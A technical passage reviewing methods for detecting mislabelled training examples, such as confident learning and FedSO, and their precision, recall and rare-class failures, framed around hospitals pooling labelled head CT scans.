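On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web, confident learning flagged 19.8% of the examples. Since 19.2% of all examples were mislabelled, it estimated the noise rate almost exactly. But its precision was only 46%, meaning that fewer than half of the flagged examples were mislabelled. In a sample of 5,000 photographs, that means about 530 of the 990 flags were on correct labels, and about 500 wrong labels went unflagged.

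The label-swap audit gave a much worse estimate of the noise rate on the same photographs, 13.1%, but a better list. It flagged about 655 photographs, of which some 485 had wrong labels, compared with 456 for confident learning. Even a hospital that knew its noise rate would get the worse list if it chose the detector with the closest estimate.

The identity does give the hospitals one usable upper limit on precision. Recall can't exceed 1, so precision can't exceed ρ divided by the reading. If the hospitals have good outside evidence that at most 3% of their labels are wrong, and the code flags 6% of the scans, at least half of the flags must be false. There is no matching lower limit, because recall could be close to zero.

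### What reviewers found when they looked

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten widely used datasets, without planting any errors, and paid people to check the flags. Reviewers checked every flag in eight of the datasets and a random sample of flags in the two largest. For each item, five online workers chose between the existing label, the label the detector suggested, both, or neither. The researchers counted a flag as confirmed if fewer than three of the five chose the existing label.

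On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags. The published counts give these shares for each dataset:

| Dataset | Content | Share of data flagged | Flags checked | Confirmed | Majority chose the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.0% | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 7.9% | 2,360 | 19% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 2.8% | 275 | 20% | 7% |
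| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 22.4% | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 10.9% | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 5.2% | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 5.3% | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 13.5% | 2,500 | 75% | 42% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.2% | 93 | 88% | 24% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.5% | 307 | 90% | Not reported |

Only ImageNet and IMDB are within 20 percentage points of the average, so it describes few of these datasets well. The share of labels flagged doesn't help predict how many flags are right either. The detector flagged 1.0% of MNIST and 1.5% of AudioSet, but reviewers confirmed 15% of the MNIST flags and 90% of the AudioSet flags. If the hospitals' 60 flags were right at the MNIST rate, 9 would be correct, and at the AudioSet rate, 54 would be.

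A team that can open its data can estimate the precision of its flags to within about 14 percentage points by reviewing 50 of them chosen at random. This needn't cost much, since Northcutt and colleagues spent only $1,623 on online workers for their whole study. The hospitals can't review any flags, and none of the ten datasets is medical, so they have little reason to think one row of the table applies to them more than another.

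The confirmed flags also include some labels that nobody established were wrong. For 552 of the 725 confirmed flags on film reviews, the workers reached no majority for any answer, which makes those labels doubtful.

Confident learning looks far more precise in experiments with many errors. On CIFAR-10 with 8 to 58% of the labels wrong, Li, Fan and colleagues measured a precision of 92 to 97%, whereas reviewers confirmed 20% of the flags on the original test labels. Li, Fan and colleagues used a newer network, which probably explains part of the gap, but the original labels also contain far fewer errors to find. A smaller bias lowers the measured precision. Li, Fan and colleagues treated the original CIFAR-100 labels as clean, although reviewers had rejected 585 of its 10,000 test labels, so some of the flags counted as false were probably right.

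#### The errors that nobody flagged

Checking flags measures precision but not recall. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues therefore also asked experts to examine unflagged images. The experts looked at one flagged and one unflagged image per class, except in the 66 of 1,000 classes that had no flags, for a total of 1,934 images. At least two experts judged each image, and they discussed the 23% on which they had disagreed.

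Reviewers rejected the labels of 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Because the detector had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the researchers estimate that about 20% of all the labels are wrong. The confirmed flags alone had suggested 6%, so the detector had found less than a third of the errors.

That figure is hard to interpret because more than half of the rejected labels on unflagged images were on pictures showing two of the classes at once. The experts preferred the detector's suggested label for only 3.2% of the unflagged images, compared with 17.7% of the flagged ones. A head scan can likewise show both a subdural and an epidural bleed. If the hospitals allow only one label per scan, whether a label naming only one of the bleeds is an error depends on their definitions, so a detector can't determine it.

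The online workers rejected the original labels on 42.2% of the flagged images, almost the same share as the experts rejected on the same images. But the workers accepted the detector's suggested label for 24.7% of the images, compared with 17.7% for the experts. The experts more often recognised that neither label was right, and they spent 67 seconds on each image, while the workers spent five.

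#### Flags that people would reject

An earlier check of ImageNet also produced a mixed result. The paper that introduced confident learning reports that 58% of 500 randomly chosen flags from the training set were errors, images with several valid labels, or "ontological issues". The reviewers found nothing wrong with the other 42%. Ontological issues come from the list of classes, as when "tub" and "bathtub" are separate labels. Because the 58% includes these issues and the images with several valid labels, the share of plainly wrong labels was lower.

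Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, compared flags with the judgement of a crowd. They used the roughly 50 human labels per image in CIFAR-10H and defined the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the given label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

An image's uncertainty is 0 if everyone chose the given label and 2 if everyone chose the same different one. More than 30% of the images that confident learning flagged had an uncertainty of 0. Zhang and Evans then counted a flag as right if the uncertainty was above 0.5, which can be true even when 70% of people chose the given label. Precision stayed below 25% no matter how many images they flagged.

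Northcutt and colleagues looked at false flags and found that, in some of them, the model had given a wrong class too high a probability, enough to pass that class's threshold. One of these images showed only a small part of an old sewing machine. Another was correctly labelled "airplane" but showed the runway from inside the cockpit. A third was a badly drawn 5. When the model gives the true class too low a probability, the method misses real errors.

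Head scans surely have their equivalents, such as a slice that catches only the edge of a bleed or a patient lying at an unusual angle. A radiologist who saw three or four such flags in a row would stop trusting flags of that kind, but in the enclave nobody can look at the flagged scans.

### No detector wins everywhere

No detector was best throughout *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), so it doesn't identify a single one that the hospitals could approve for natural errors. *AQuA* compared four detectors on 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series, with four kinds of planted errors. The detectors were confident learning, AUM, SimiFeat, which compares each label with those of the most similar examples, and CINCER, which looks for suspicious examples to show to an expert. On average, SimiFeat did best and confident learning worst. But confident learning came first by a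 wide margin on credit card fraud when the errors depended on the true class, scoring 87 out of 100 against 72 for SimiFeat.

Goswami and colleagues' ranking is less informative than it seems, because a detector can rank well while flagging too little to be of any use. They scored detectors by weighted F1, which averages the F1 for finding wrong labels and the F1 for recognising right ones, weighted by the number of each. They planted errors at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, and a detector that never flagged anything would average 75.8 over those three rates. With uniformly random errors, AUM scored between 75 and 76 on nearly every dataset, which suggests that it flagged very little. On chest X-rays, the only medical images in the comparison, no detector scored above 75.2 for such errors, which is lower than the score for flagging nothing.

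Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, used the ordinary F1 and compared planted errors with human ones. Their own detector applies confident learning to a simple classifier, which they train on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. They also tried CLIP with no training on the labels at all, flagging an image if its closest class name differed from its label. These are the F1 scores on CIFAR-100:

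| Detector | 30% planted errors, one wrong class for each true class | Human errors (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning on CLIP features | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Confident learning, whole network trained | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| SimiFeat | 0.723 | 0.770 |
| TracIn | 0.715 | 0.774 |
| CLIP alone | 0.686 | 0.779 |

On the human errors, the detectors rank in exactly the reverse order. The differences in the last column are small, and CLIP alone came last on CIFAR-10's human labels, so these results don't establish that it is the best choice for human errors. But anyone who chose a detector by its results on the planted errors would have chosen the one that did worst on the human errors. The hospitals would run the same risk if they planted errors in their own data to test a detector before approving it.

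More recent work has not produced a clear winner either, including the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues. For users who know nothing about their noise, they recommend by default averaging the model's probabilities over all epochs and comparing the observed label's average with the highest average among the other labels. This method was near the top in all their tests and needs only one training run, so it is a sensible choice for an enclave. However, they set each detector to flag exactly as many examples as there were errors. The hospitals don't know that number, so they can't expect the same results.

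Natural errors were also harder to detect than synthetic ones in datasets for finding and outlining objects in images, where a label can be missing or misplaced as well as wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested three error detectors on real annotation errors that people had validated. All three performed poorly, although earlier studies had reported good results for such methods on synthetic errors.

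### Deleting, keeping and relabelling

Flags with 50% precision may be good enough for one use and harmful for another. The code can delete a correct label, keep a wrong one, or replace a label with a wrong one.

Deleting flagged examples lowers the noise rate whenever the detector flags a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones, even at a precision of 15%. In the table at the start of this section, deletion at a noise rate of 1% leaves one wrong label among about 940 scans, a noise rate of 0.1%. It also removes about 50 correctly labelled scans, which is a greater loss if they come from a rare class.

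With plenty of data, deleting correctly labelled examples can have a negligible effect on accuracy. When Li, Fan and colleagues deleted the examples their audit had flagged in datasets with clean labels, accuracy changed by at most 0.13 percentage points, but the audit had flagged at most 1.2% of the examples. Goswami and colleagues also cleaned datasets to which they had added no errors, and some models became much worse. Deleting the examples flagged by confident learning lowered the final model's weighted F1 from 74 to 46 on CIFAR-10 and from 56 to 25 on the chest X-rays. On recordings of whale calls, each of the four detectors lowered it from 68 to somewhere between 34 and 53. Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, so a better-trained model might have avoided some of this. They also point out that nobody knows how to tune a detector well without knowing where the errors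 are.

Keeping wrong labels does little harm to training when there are few of them. With 5.2% of the CIFAR-10H labels wrong, deleting the examples the audit flagged raised accuracy only from 96.6% to 97.0%, though the audit had found just a quarter of the errors. With about 60% of labels wrong, deleting flagged examples raised accuracy by 28 to 47 percentage points.

Wrong labels in the held-out data can also make the worse of two models look better. Northcutt and colleagues compared ResNet-50, an image network, with the smaller ResNet-18 on versions of ImageNet's validation set with different shares of errors. ResNet-50 always scored higher on the original labels, but ResNet-18 overtook it on the corrected labels once about 9% of the images had a correctable error. They suggest that larger networks learn to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes, which raises their scores on the original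 labels. A ResNet-50 had proposed the corrections, which may have influenced this result. Still, hospitals that choose between models by their accuracy on sealed scans face the same problem and could not correct the labels to check.

Relabelling is the riskiest use, because every false flag can turn a right label into a wrong one. Let a be the probability that the detector's suggestion is correct when the existing label is wrong. Of all the flags, a share P × a leads to a repair and a share 1 − P spoils a correct label, so relabelling reduces the number of errors only if

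P > 1 ÷ (1 + a)

Relabelling flagged scans without confirmation reduces noise only if precision exceeds 50%, even when the audit suggests the true class for every wrong label it flags. Li, Fan and colleagues found that their audit suggested the true class for 39 to 93% of wrong labels, with a median of 73%. At 73%, precision has to exceed 58%, which is almost exactly the precision of the hospitals' 60 flags. Relabelling those scans would repair about 26 labels and spoil 25, leaving the noise rate at about 5%. Deleting them would lower it to 1.6%.

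The reviewers' counts allow the same comparison for nine of the ten benchmark datasets. On ImageNet, replacing every flagged label with the detector's suggestion would have repaired 1,428 labels and spoiled 2,524. It would have spoiled more labels than it repaired on six of the nine datasets, all except QuickDraw, 20news and Amazon Reviews. Some of the repairs would also have been wrong. For example, one ImageNet picture showed a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a scorpion. Its label was "tick", the detector suggested "scorpion", and the online workers agreed with the suggestion.

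## Correct labels that look wrong: rare classes and unusual contributors

Of the hospitals' 60 flags, 25 are on correct labels, and those 25 are unlikely to be a random sample. A wrong label is only one of several reasons for low self-confidence. The four invented scans below are all labelled "epidural", and an out-of-fold model gives each an epidural probability of 0.10.

| Scan | Why the probability is low | Is the label right? |
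|---|---|---|
| A | The bleed is subdural, and someone chose the wrong label | No |
| B | The bleed is epidural, but the patient moved and the image is blurred | Yes |
| C | The bleed is clearly epidural, but the model had few epidural scans to learn from | Yes |
| D | Both kinds of bleed are visible, and this hospital always names the epidural one | Depends on the agreed definition |

A detector that uses only self-confidence cannot tell these scans apart. Separating B from A without opening the image mostly requires a better model. For C and D, the code can also use the number of scans with each label and the record of which hospital sent each one.

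### Why rare classes have high losses

The head CT collection that Peng and colleagues used has 20,069 subdural slices and 1,139 epidural ones in its training set, a ratio of 17.6 to 1. Suppose an epidural slice has features that are five times as common in epidural bleeds as in subdural ones. If those are the only two candidates, a perfectly calibrated model gives "epidural" odds of 5 ÷ 17.6 = 0.28, which is a probability of 0.22 and a loss of 1.5 for the correct label.

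Suppose an example from one of two equally common classes carries the other's label. If it looks 3.5 times as typical of its true class as of the labelled one, its label gets a probability of 1 ÷ 4.5 = 0.22, and its loss is also 1.5. No cut-off on the loss can separate this example from the first, even though only the first example's image supports its label.

Training makes the overlap worse. Common classes contribute more examples to the weight updates, so a network learns them first and tends to predict them for everything else. In *Combating Noisy Labels in Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) changed 20% of the labels in a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. The losses of the mislabelled examples overlapped heavily with those of correctly labelled examples from the rare class.

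This complicates the remedy of recording losses before the network memorises wrong labels. Wrong labels stand out most early in training, but so do correct labels on rare classes. Waiting until the network has learned the rare classes also gives it time to memorise the wrong labels.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data*, add a second difficulty, which is that errors from common classes can swamp a rare one. The hospitals' transition matrix shows how quickly this happens. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 scans are epidural, 200 are subdural and 780 show no bleed. The expected number of "epidural" labels is then

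780 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.80 = 7.8 + 10 + 16 = 33.8

More than half of those labels are wrong, although the noise rate for the whole collection is only 3.6%. The class also looks larger than it is, with 34 labels for 20 scans, so code meant to protect rare classes by counting labels may fail to identify the rare ones.

A detector therefore has some reason to distrust rare labels, since many of them are probably wrong. But the 16 correct ones are nearly all the epidural scans the hospitals have, and a detector that throws out all 34 leaves the model with none to learn from.

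### Distance instead of loss

Researchers first responded by looking for a signal that depends less on class size. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise*, use the features of an image, the list of numbers that a network computes before its final classification layer. Their small-distance rule works on one observed label at a time:

1. Average the features of all examples with that label and rescale the result to a standard length, which gives the class prototype.
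2. Measure each example's squared distance from the prototype.
3. Fit two bell curves to the distances and treat the examples in the nearer group as correctly labelled.
4. Recompute the prototype from that group alone, then split the class again.

The rule compares epidural scans only with other scans labelled "epidural", so their losses don't have to be as low as those of a class with hundreds of examples. It also avoids using the final layer, where the preference for common classes causes much of the harm.

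Wei and colleagues tested the distances on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. The table gives the average within-class AUC, for which 50% is chance.

| Class size | 20% wrong labels | 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 images | 95% | 92% |
| 20 to 100 images | 93% | 87% |
| Fewer than 20 images | 83% | 74% |

Distance works less well in small classes, which is where the hospitals would need it most, but it still works. When Wei and colleagues replaced *DivideMix*'s loss-based split with the rule, test accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points on unbalanced data and stayed about the same on balanced data.

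Lu and colleagues object that the prototype comes from the observed labels, so in a heavily contaminated class it may represent the wrong examples. With 16 correct and 18 wrong "epidural" labels, their average could lie closer to the other classes than to a real epidural bleed.

Their own method, TABASCO, uses two measures. One starts from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a label. They prove that two examples with the same label get nearly the same divergence if the model gives that label nearly the same probability. In a rare class it often does, because it predicts a common class for correct and wrong labels alike. TABASCO therefore multiplies the divergence by

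highest probability for any class ÷ probability of the observed label

up to a cap that depends on the class averages. Take two scans labelled "epidural", each with an epidural probability of 0.10. If the model divides the rest equally between "no bleed" and "subdural", the factor is 0.45 ÷ 0.10 = 4.5. If it gives "subdural" 0.85, the factor is 8.5. The second scan becomes more suspicious because the model favours one particular alternative.

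This helps less when all the wrong labels in a class come from the same other class, since the model may then give similar predictions for every example with that label. For this case, TABASCO has a second measure, the similarity between an example's features and the centre of a group of confidently predicted examples. It uses whichever measure better separates the class into two groups. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the confident examples in a rare class may be the mislabelled ones, so the code must still determine which group has the correct labels.

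Both methods split a class by fitting two bell curves. Wei and colleagues admit that the fit may flag examples even when every label is right, as it can in *DivideMix*. *DivideMix* fits one mixture to the whole dataset, while the small-distance rule fits one per class, so a correctly labelled class of 20 epidural scans could lose five or six of its most unusual members. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the true share of wrong labels, but the observed labels alone do not determine that share.

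Fang and colleagues compare a network's predictions for a lightly altered copy of an image and a heavily altered one, rather than using distances. They reason that wrong labels are scattered, so the network fits them less firmly than it fits even a rare class, and its predictions for mislabelled images change more between the two copies. Predictions for a blurred but correctly labelled scan might well change as much, so the test seems better suited to scan C than to scan B.

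### Do confident learning's thresholds handle imbalance?

Confident learning's class thresholds should help when a model gives a rare class low probabilities throughout. Northcutt and colleagues go further and say their Theorem 2 shows that the method is robust to class imbalance.

The theorem requires every class to have at least one example but otherwise assumes nothing about class size. It allows for small classes only by accounting for rounding. If the noise rate is 0.39 and a class has five examples, the closest the method can come is two out of five, or 0.40. But the theorem also assumes that the model's errors stay within a limit, and a model trained on only five examples of a class is the most likely to exceed it. Under the theorem, then, imbalance does no harm as long as it does not push the model's errors past that limit.

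Their intermediate result allows a model to stretch or shift all its probabilities for a class, but imbalance multiplies the odds instead. Here are three correctly labelled epidural scans, first with equally common classes and then with subdural scans 17.6 times as common:

| Scan | Epidural probability, equal classes | Epidural probability, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
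| 3 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Threshold | 0.68 | 0.24 |

The threshold falls with the probabilities, which is better than a fixed cut-off. But scan 2 meets the threshold in the first case and falls below it in the second, although the image has not changed. The code then flags scan 2 if its subdural probability of 0.81 reaches the subdural threshold.

#### The Amazon Reviews experiment

Northcutt and colleagues tested the claim on Amazon product reviews. They removed the two-star and four-star reviews as ambiguous; of the rest, 79% had five stars, 12% three stars and 9% one star. They used five-fold cross-validation and measured accuracy on held-out reviews with their original labels.

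The collection had too few errors for a clear test, an estimated 4% at most. The researchers therefore combined 244,000 reviews that confident learning had flagged with a random selection of the others, making a training set of about a million reviews with an estimated noise rate of 24%. After 50 passes through the data, a classifier trained on the full set reached 84.4% accuracy. Removing the labels flagged by the confident joint before training raised that to 90.1%.

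Flagging every label that differs from the most probable class did almost as well, at 90.0%. This rule has no thresholds, so the thresholds cannot account for much of the gain. The thresholds made a larger difference after five passes (86.4% against 85.2%), and using them also meant removing fewer reviews (246,000 instead of 291,000).

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on imbalanced classes. A classifier that gave every review five stars would be right about 79% of the time without recognising any one-star reviews, and the main results do not report accuracy by class. The training set also favours the method, because confident learning had already flagged about a quarter of the labels in it.

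The smallest class made up only 9% of the collection, but that is about 900,000 of roughly ten million reviews, so an average over that class is very stable. The experiment therefore has little bearing on a hospital with 20 epidural scans.

Sarcastic reviews are a hard case. One reviewer gave a single star and wrote, "So this is what today's music has become?" Confident learning suggested five stars. Northcutt and colleagues report that most of the flagged labels they looked at were reasonable to question, except those on sarcastic reviews, which a model that averages word meanings handles badly. The researchers could recognise this pattern because they could read the reviews.

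#### A class of 20 examples

If the self-confidence of epidural scans has a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold averaged over 20 of them has a standard error of 0.3 ÷ √20, or about 0.07. With 2,000 scans, it would be about 0.007. A different 20 scans could easily have given a threshold of 0.30 or 0.50 instead of 0.40, and every scan with an epidural probability between the old and new thresholds would then be counted differently in the confident joint.

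The 20 scans also provide fewer than 20 independent examples if several show the same patient. Peng and colleagues' training set has about ten slices per patient, so 20 epidural slices could come from two people. The hospitals should keep each patient's slices in one fold, but the model would then have only one patient's epidural bleed to learn from before assessing the other's.

Scaling the counts magnifies small differences. Suppose the code counts ten of the 20 scans as epidural, counts two as subdural and leaves out eight. It estimates that 2 ÷ 12, or 17%, of the labels are wrong. With one subdural scan instead of two, the estimate is 9%, and with three it is 23%.

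An experiment by Peng and colleagues is closer to this situation than the Amazon reviews are. They divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among 20 contributors, made 40% of the labels wrong and let each contributor run confident learning with its own thresholds. On CIFAR-10, where contributors averaged 250 images per class, the method kept 53% of the labels, and accuracy rose from 73% without cleaning to 79% with it. On CIFAR-100, where they averaged 25 images per class, the method kept only 30% of the labels. Since 60% were correct, it must have discarded at least half of the correct ones. Accuracy fell from 41% to 22%.

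Small classes are probably not the only cause, since CIFAR-100 is also harder and the models that made the predictions were weaker. But the result is a reason to be wary of giving each hospital its own thresholds. Pooling the hospitals gives larger classes but treats their labelling habits as identical.

Calibration is a partial remedy. It stopped detectors from over-flagging small classes in experiments by Chibane and colleagues. To use it, the hospitals would have to double-read some epidural scans before sealing the data, and with only 20 in all, they have few to spare.

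### One prediction, two contributors

The hospital a scan comes from can change what a low probability means. If a model gives the label "epidural" a probability of 0.05, the label is very doubtful at a hospital that often mislabels subdural bleeds as "epidural". At a hospital that almost never makes this mistake, the label itself is good evidence that the bleed is epidural.

FedSO, which Peng and colleagues published in November 2026, calculates a trust for each label: the estimated probability that the label is correct given the image, the label and the contributor. The final model trains on every example with its original label, and each example is weighted by its trust.

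#### How FedSO calculates trust

Each contributor divides its data into two halves, keeping each patient's images in the same half. Federated training then produces two models, called teachers, each from a different half of every contributor's data. Each label gets its score from the teacher that did not train on it. Both teachers start from a network that has learned image features without labels.

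Scoring with a teacher model that spans all the contributors also helps when they make different mistakes. If one hospital labels subdural bleeds "epidural" and another labels them "no bleed", their errors push the teacher towards different wrong answers and partly cancel, while the appearance of a subdural bleed is common to both hospitals.

Let q(c) be the teacher's calibrated probability for class c, and m(c) its average probability for that class over many examples. Hospital h has its own class mix π_h(c), the share of its scans that truly belong to class c, and its own transition matrix T_h. For a scan with observed label j, Bayes' rule gives

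P(true class is c) ∝ [q(c) ÷ m(c)] × π_h(c) × T_h[c][j]

Dividing by m(c) removes the pooled class mix from the teacher's prediction, leaving the evidence from the image. The second factor brings in the hospital's own class mix, and the third is the probability that the hospital writes j when the true class is c. After scaling the values to add up to 1 across all classes, the value for c = j is the trust.

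No one knows π_h or T_h, so each hospital estimates them by repeating two steps. It first uses its current estimates to calculate class probabilities for every scan, then updates the estimates by adding up those probabilities. A scan labelled "epidural" that comes out as 70% epidural and 30% subdural adds 0.7 to the correctly labelled epidural scans and 0.3 to the subdural scans labelled "epidural". The code scores each scan using estimates made from other scans, so that the scan's own label does not influence those estimates.

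Here too, the estimate for a small class depends less on its own examples. To stabilise the matrix, the method adds imaginary examples to each row, half of them correctly labelled. It chooses how many to add by testing how well the result predicts held-out labels. If it adds 25 and a hospital has eight epidural scans, all correctly labelled, the estimated chance of a correct label is (12.5 + 8) ÷ 33 = 62%, because about three quarters of the examples in that row are imaginary. The method also never lets this estimate fall below 50%.

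#### The calculation in odds

The effect of a hospital's habits is easiest to see in odds. With w for the trust,

w ÷ (1 − w) = [q(j) ÷ (1 − q(j))] × λ

λ = [T_h[j][j] × π_h(j) ÷ m(j)] ÷ [sum over c ≠ j of a(c) × T_h[c][j] × π_h(c) ÷ m(c)]

Here a(c) = q(c) ÷ (1 − q(j)) is class c's share of the probability the teacher gives to classes other than j. The factor λ compares the chance that the hospital writes j when j is true with the chance that it writes j when one of the teacher's alternatives is true.

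Take 100 classes, a noise rate of 40%, and a label to which the teacher gives 0.05. The odds from the teacher are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053. If the contributor's class mix matches the pooled one, its habits decide the rest:

| Contributor's errors | Chance that an alternative gets this label | λ | Final odds | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all 99 other classes | 0.4 ÷ 99 = 0.004 | 148.5 | 7.8 | 0.89 |
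| One wrong label per class, and the teacher's alternatives all get this one | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| One wrong label per class, and a tenth of the alternatives' probability is on classes that get this one | 0.04 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The first contributor's label deserves trust because the teacher rated this class unlikely but possible, and a labeller who picks wrong labels at random would choose it only once in 99 errors.

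That figure depends heavily on the number of classes. With three classes and the same 40% of errors spread evenly, λ is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, and the trust is only 0.14. The hospitals do better because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose the teacher gives "epidural" a probability of 0.05 and "subdural" 0.95. With the matrix from the first section, λ is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and the trust is 0.46. The trust falls to 0.12 at a hospital that labels 30% of its subdural bleeds "epidural", and rises to 0.63 at a trauma centre with the usual labelling habits but twice the usual share of epidural bleeds.

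The same factor helps with rare classes. The epidural slice that got a probability of 0.22 because its class was rare would have a trust of 0.82 with λ at 16. A calibrated model correctly gives subdural the higher probability based on the image alone, but taking the label into account makes epidural more likely.

#### What happens without one of the parts

Peng and colleagues compared out-of-fold scores with in-sample scores, which come from the teacher that trained on the label. They used each kind alone and combined with the contributor's class mix and matrix. The figures are for CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels wrong. A label counts as accepted if its trust is at least 0.5.

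| Source of the weights | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample score alone | 26%, 25% | 15%, 19% | 86.2%, 65.0% |
| In-sample score and habits | 63%, 97% | 0.2%, 0.0% | 85.5%, 63.3% |
| Out-of-fold score alone | 3%, 0.1% | 44%, 71% | 85.8%, 61.4% |
| Out-of-fold score and habits (FedSO) | 7%, 8% | 9%, 12% | 87.8%, 68.0% |
| Equal weights for all labels | All | None | 82.1%, 62.4% |

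Out-of-fold scores alone let almost no wrong labels through, but they reject 44% and 71% of the correct ones. On CIFAR-100, the final model was slightly worse than one trained without weighting, because hard, correctly labelled images got too little weight. It learned only 73% of the correctly labelled training images, compared with 95% with FedSO's weights.

The CIFAR-100 figures imply that FedSO raised the precision of flags from 48% to 84%, while recall fell from nearly 100% to 92%. This is a very good tradeoff for data that nobody can check.

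Adding the contributor's habits to in-sample scores did the opposite. One picture of a fire engine was labelled "horse", and the teacher that had trained on it gave that label a probability of 0.94. Even a modest λ of 1.5 would raise this to 0.96, because the formula cannot detect that the teacher had memorised the label. On CIFAR-100, using the formula with in-sample scores meant accepting 97% of the wrong labels. Hospitals that approved code applying the correct formula to in-sample predictions would be worse off than with the plain score.

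Peng and colleagues also tried dropping every label with a trust below 0.5, which lowered accuracy by half a point on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100. Replacing those labels with the most probable class lowered it by 1.5 and 3.8 points. Weighting does better partly because it only requires judging the label, not choosing a replacement.

On five image datasets, two of them with human labelling errors, FedSO's final models beat the best of fifteen other methods by 2.8 to 6.2 points. The method also still worked with 100 contributors, the smallest of which had 116 images.

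### What this costs the rare classes

Giving each contributor its own class mix improved the results overall, but it also caused more correct labels to be rejected in classes that a contributor seldom has. Peng and colleagues looked at labels that a contributor used less than half as often as the others did. On CIFAR-100, 81% of these labels were wrong, so it was usually right to suspect them. But FedSO rejected 33% of the correct ones, compared with 14% when all contributors shared one class mix.

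The head CT data are the most relevant test for the hospitals. The researchers divided slices with five kinds of bleed among 20 contributors and again made 40% of the labels wrong. They measured recall, the share of slices of each kind that the final model recognised. Average recall over the five kinds was 49% for FedSO and 43% for the next best method, but recall for epidural bleeds was 5% for FedSO and 10% for the other method.

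Neither figure would be useful in a hospital, largely because the class is so small. About 60% of the 1,139 epidural slices, or some 680, kept their label. The other four classes have about 46,500 slices. If 40% of those got a wrong label and a quarter of the wrong labels were "epidural", roughly 4,650 slices would be wrongly labelled "epidural", and about seven in eight "epidural" labels would be wrong. The hospitals' noise rate is much lower, but they too would miss a failure of this kind if they saw only the average recall, unless the code also released recall for each class.

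### When hospitals break the two premises

The formula for trust assumes that the errors within each hospital are class-conditional and that each class looks the same at every hospital.

The first assumption fails when radiologists mislabel difficult scans more often than clear ones. With the earlier error rates of 5% for clear epidural scans and 35% for difficult ones, a single matrix uses about 20% for both. The trust in a label is then too low for clear scans and too high for difficult ones, where the hospitals most need a warning.

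In Peng and colleagues' tests, the trust score was worse at detecting human labelling errors than planted ones. Its AUC was 0.977 with planted errors and 0.944 with human ones on CIFAR-10, and 0.965 and 0.889 on CIFAR-100. Part of the reason is that people tend to confuse the same classes, so their errors don't cancel out in the teachers. On images they had not trained on, the teachers predicted about 13% of the human errors, compared with 5% and 0.6% of the planted ones.

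The second assumption fails if the hospitals use different scanners or slice thicknesses. Suppose the seventh hospital has an old scanner, and a teacher trained mostly on the other nine hospitals' images classifies its epidural bleeds as subdural. The hospital could be mislabelling subdural bleeds as epidural, or its images could look different. The method assumes the images don't differ, so it raises the hospital's estimated error rate and treats all of its correct epidural labels as less reliable.

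The experiments do not show how serious this would be, because each artificial contributor received a share of the same collection. The shares differed in their mix of classes but not in the equipment used to collect them. Peng and colleagues name hospitals as a case where appearance may differ and leave that case to future work.

They also acknowledge that a judgement based on images cannot distinguish a labelling convention from an error. If one hospital labels old, healed bleeds "no bleed" because its doctors only record acute ones, FedSO would treat this as a consistent mistake, although the labels are wrong only by the other hospitals' rules. Two radiologists could settle the question by phone, but someone would first have to notice the pattern.

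In an enclave, the method would need a record of which hospital sent each scan. The two teachers each train on a little under half the data, so together they take about as much computation as one extra training run, plus the label-free pretraining. Four-fold confident learning takes three extra runs. Nobody has published a version of the method for enclaves, but training should be simpler there than in a federation because the scans are pooled.

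### Judging examples or judging contributors

*FedRG* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the method that came second on the head CT data. It starts from the problem of rare classes, since a class that is common overall may be rare at one contributor and have a high loss there whether or not its labels are correct. The method groups images by features learned without any labels, then checks whether each label fits its image's group.

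Suppose the scans form two groups, and one scan belongs 90% to the first and 10% to the second. If scans labelled "subdural" are 85% in the first group and 15% in the second, the label "subdural" scores 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78 for this scan. If scans labelled "epidural" are 20% in the first group and 80% in the second, "epidural" scores 0.26 and looks suspicious. Each contributor has its own transition matrix, and replacing these with a shared one made the results worse.

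Wen and colleagues report that FedRG reached 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 59% for the next best method, when 40% of the labels were wrong and the errors were symmetric, with the same pattern for every contributor. FedRG still divides each contributor's examples by fitting two bell curves, so it will probably flag some labels at a hospital that made no mistakes. A rare bleed may also have too few scans to form a group of its own.

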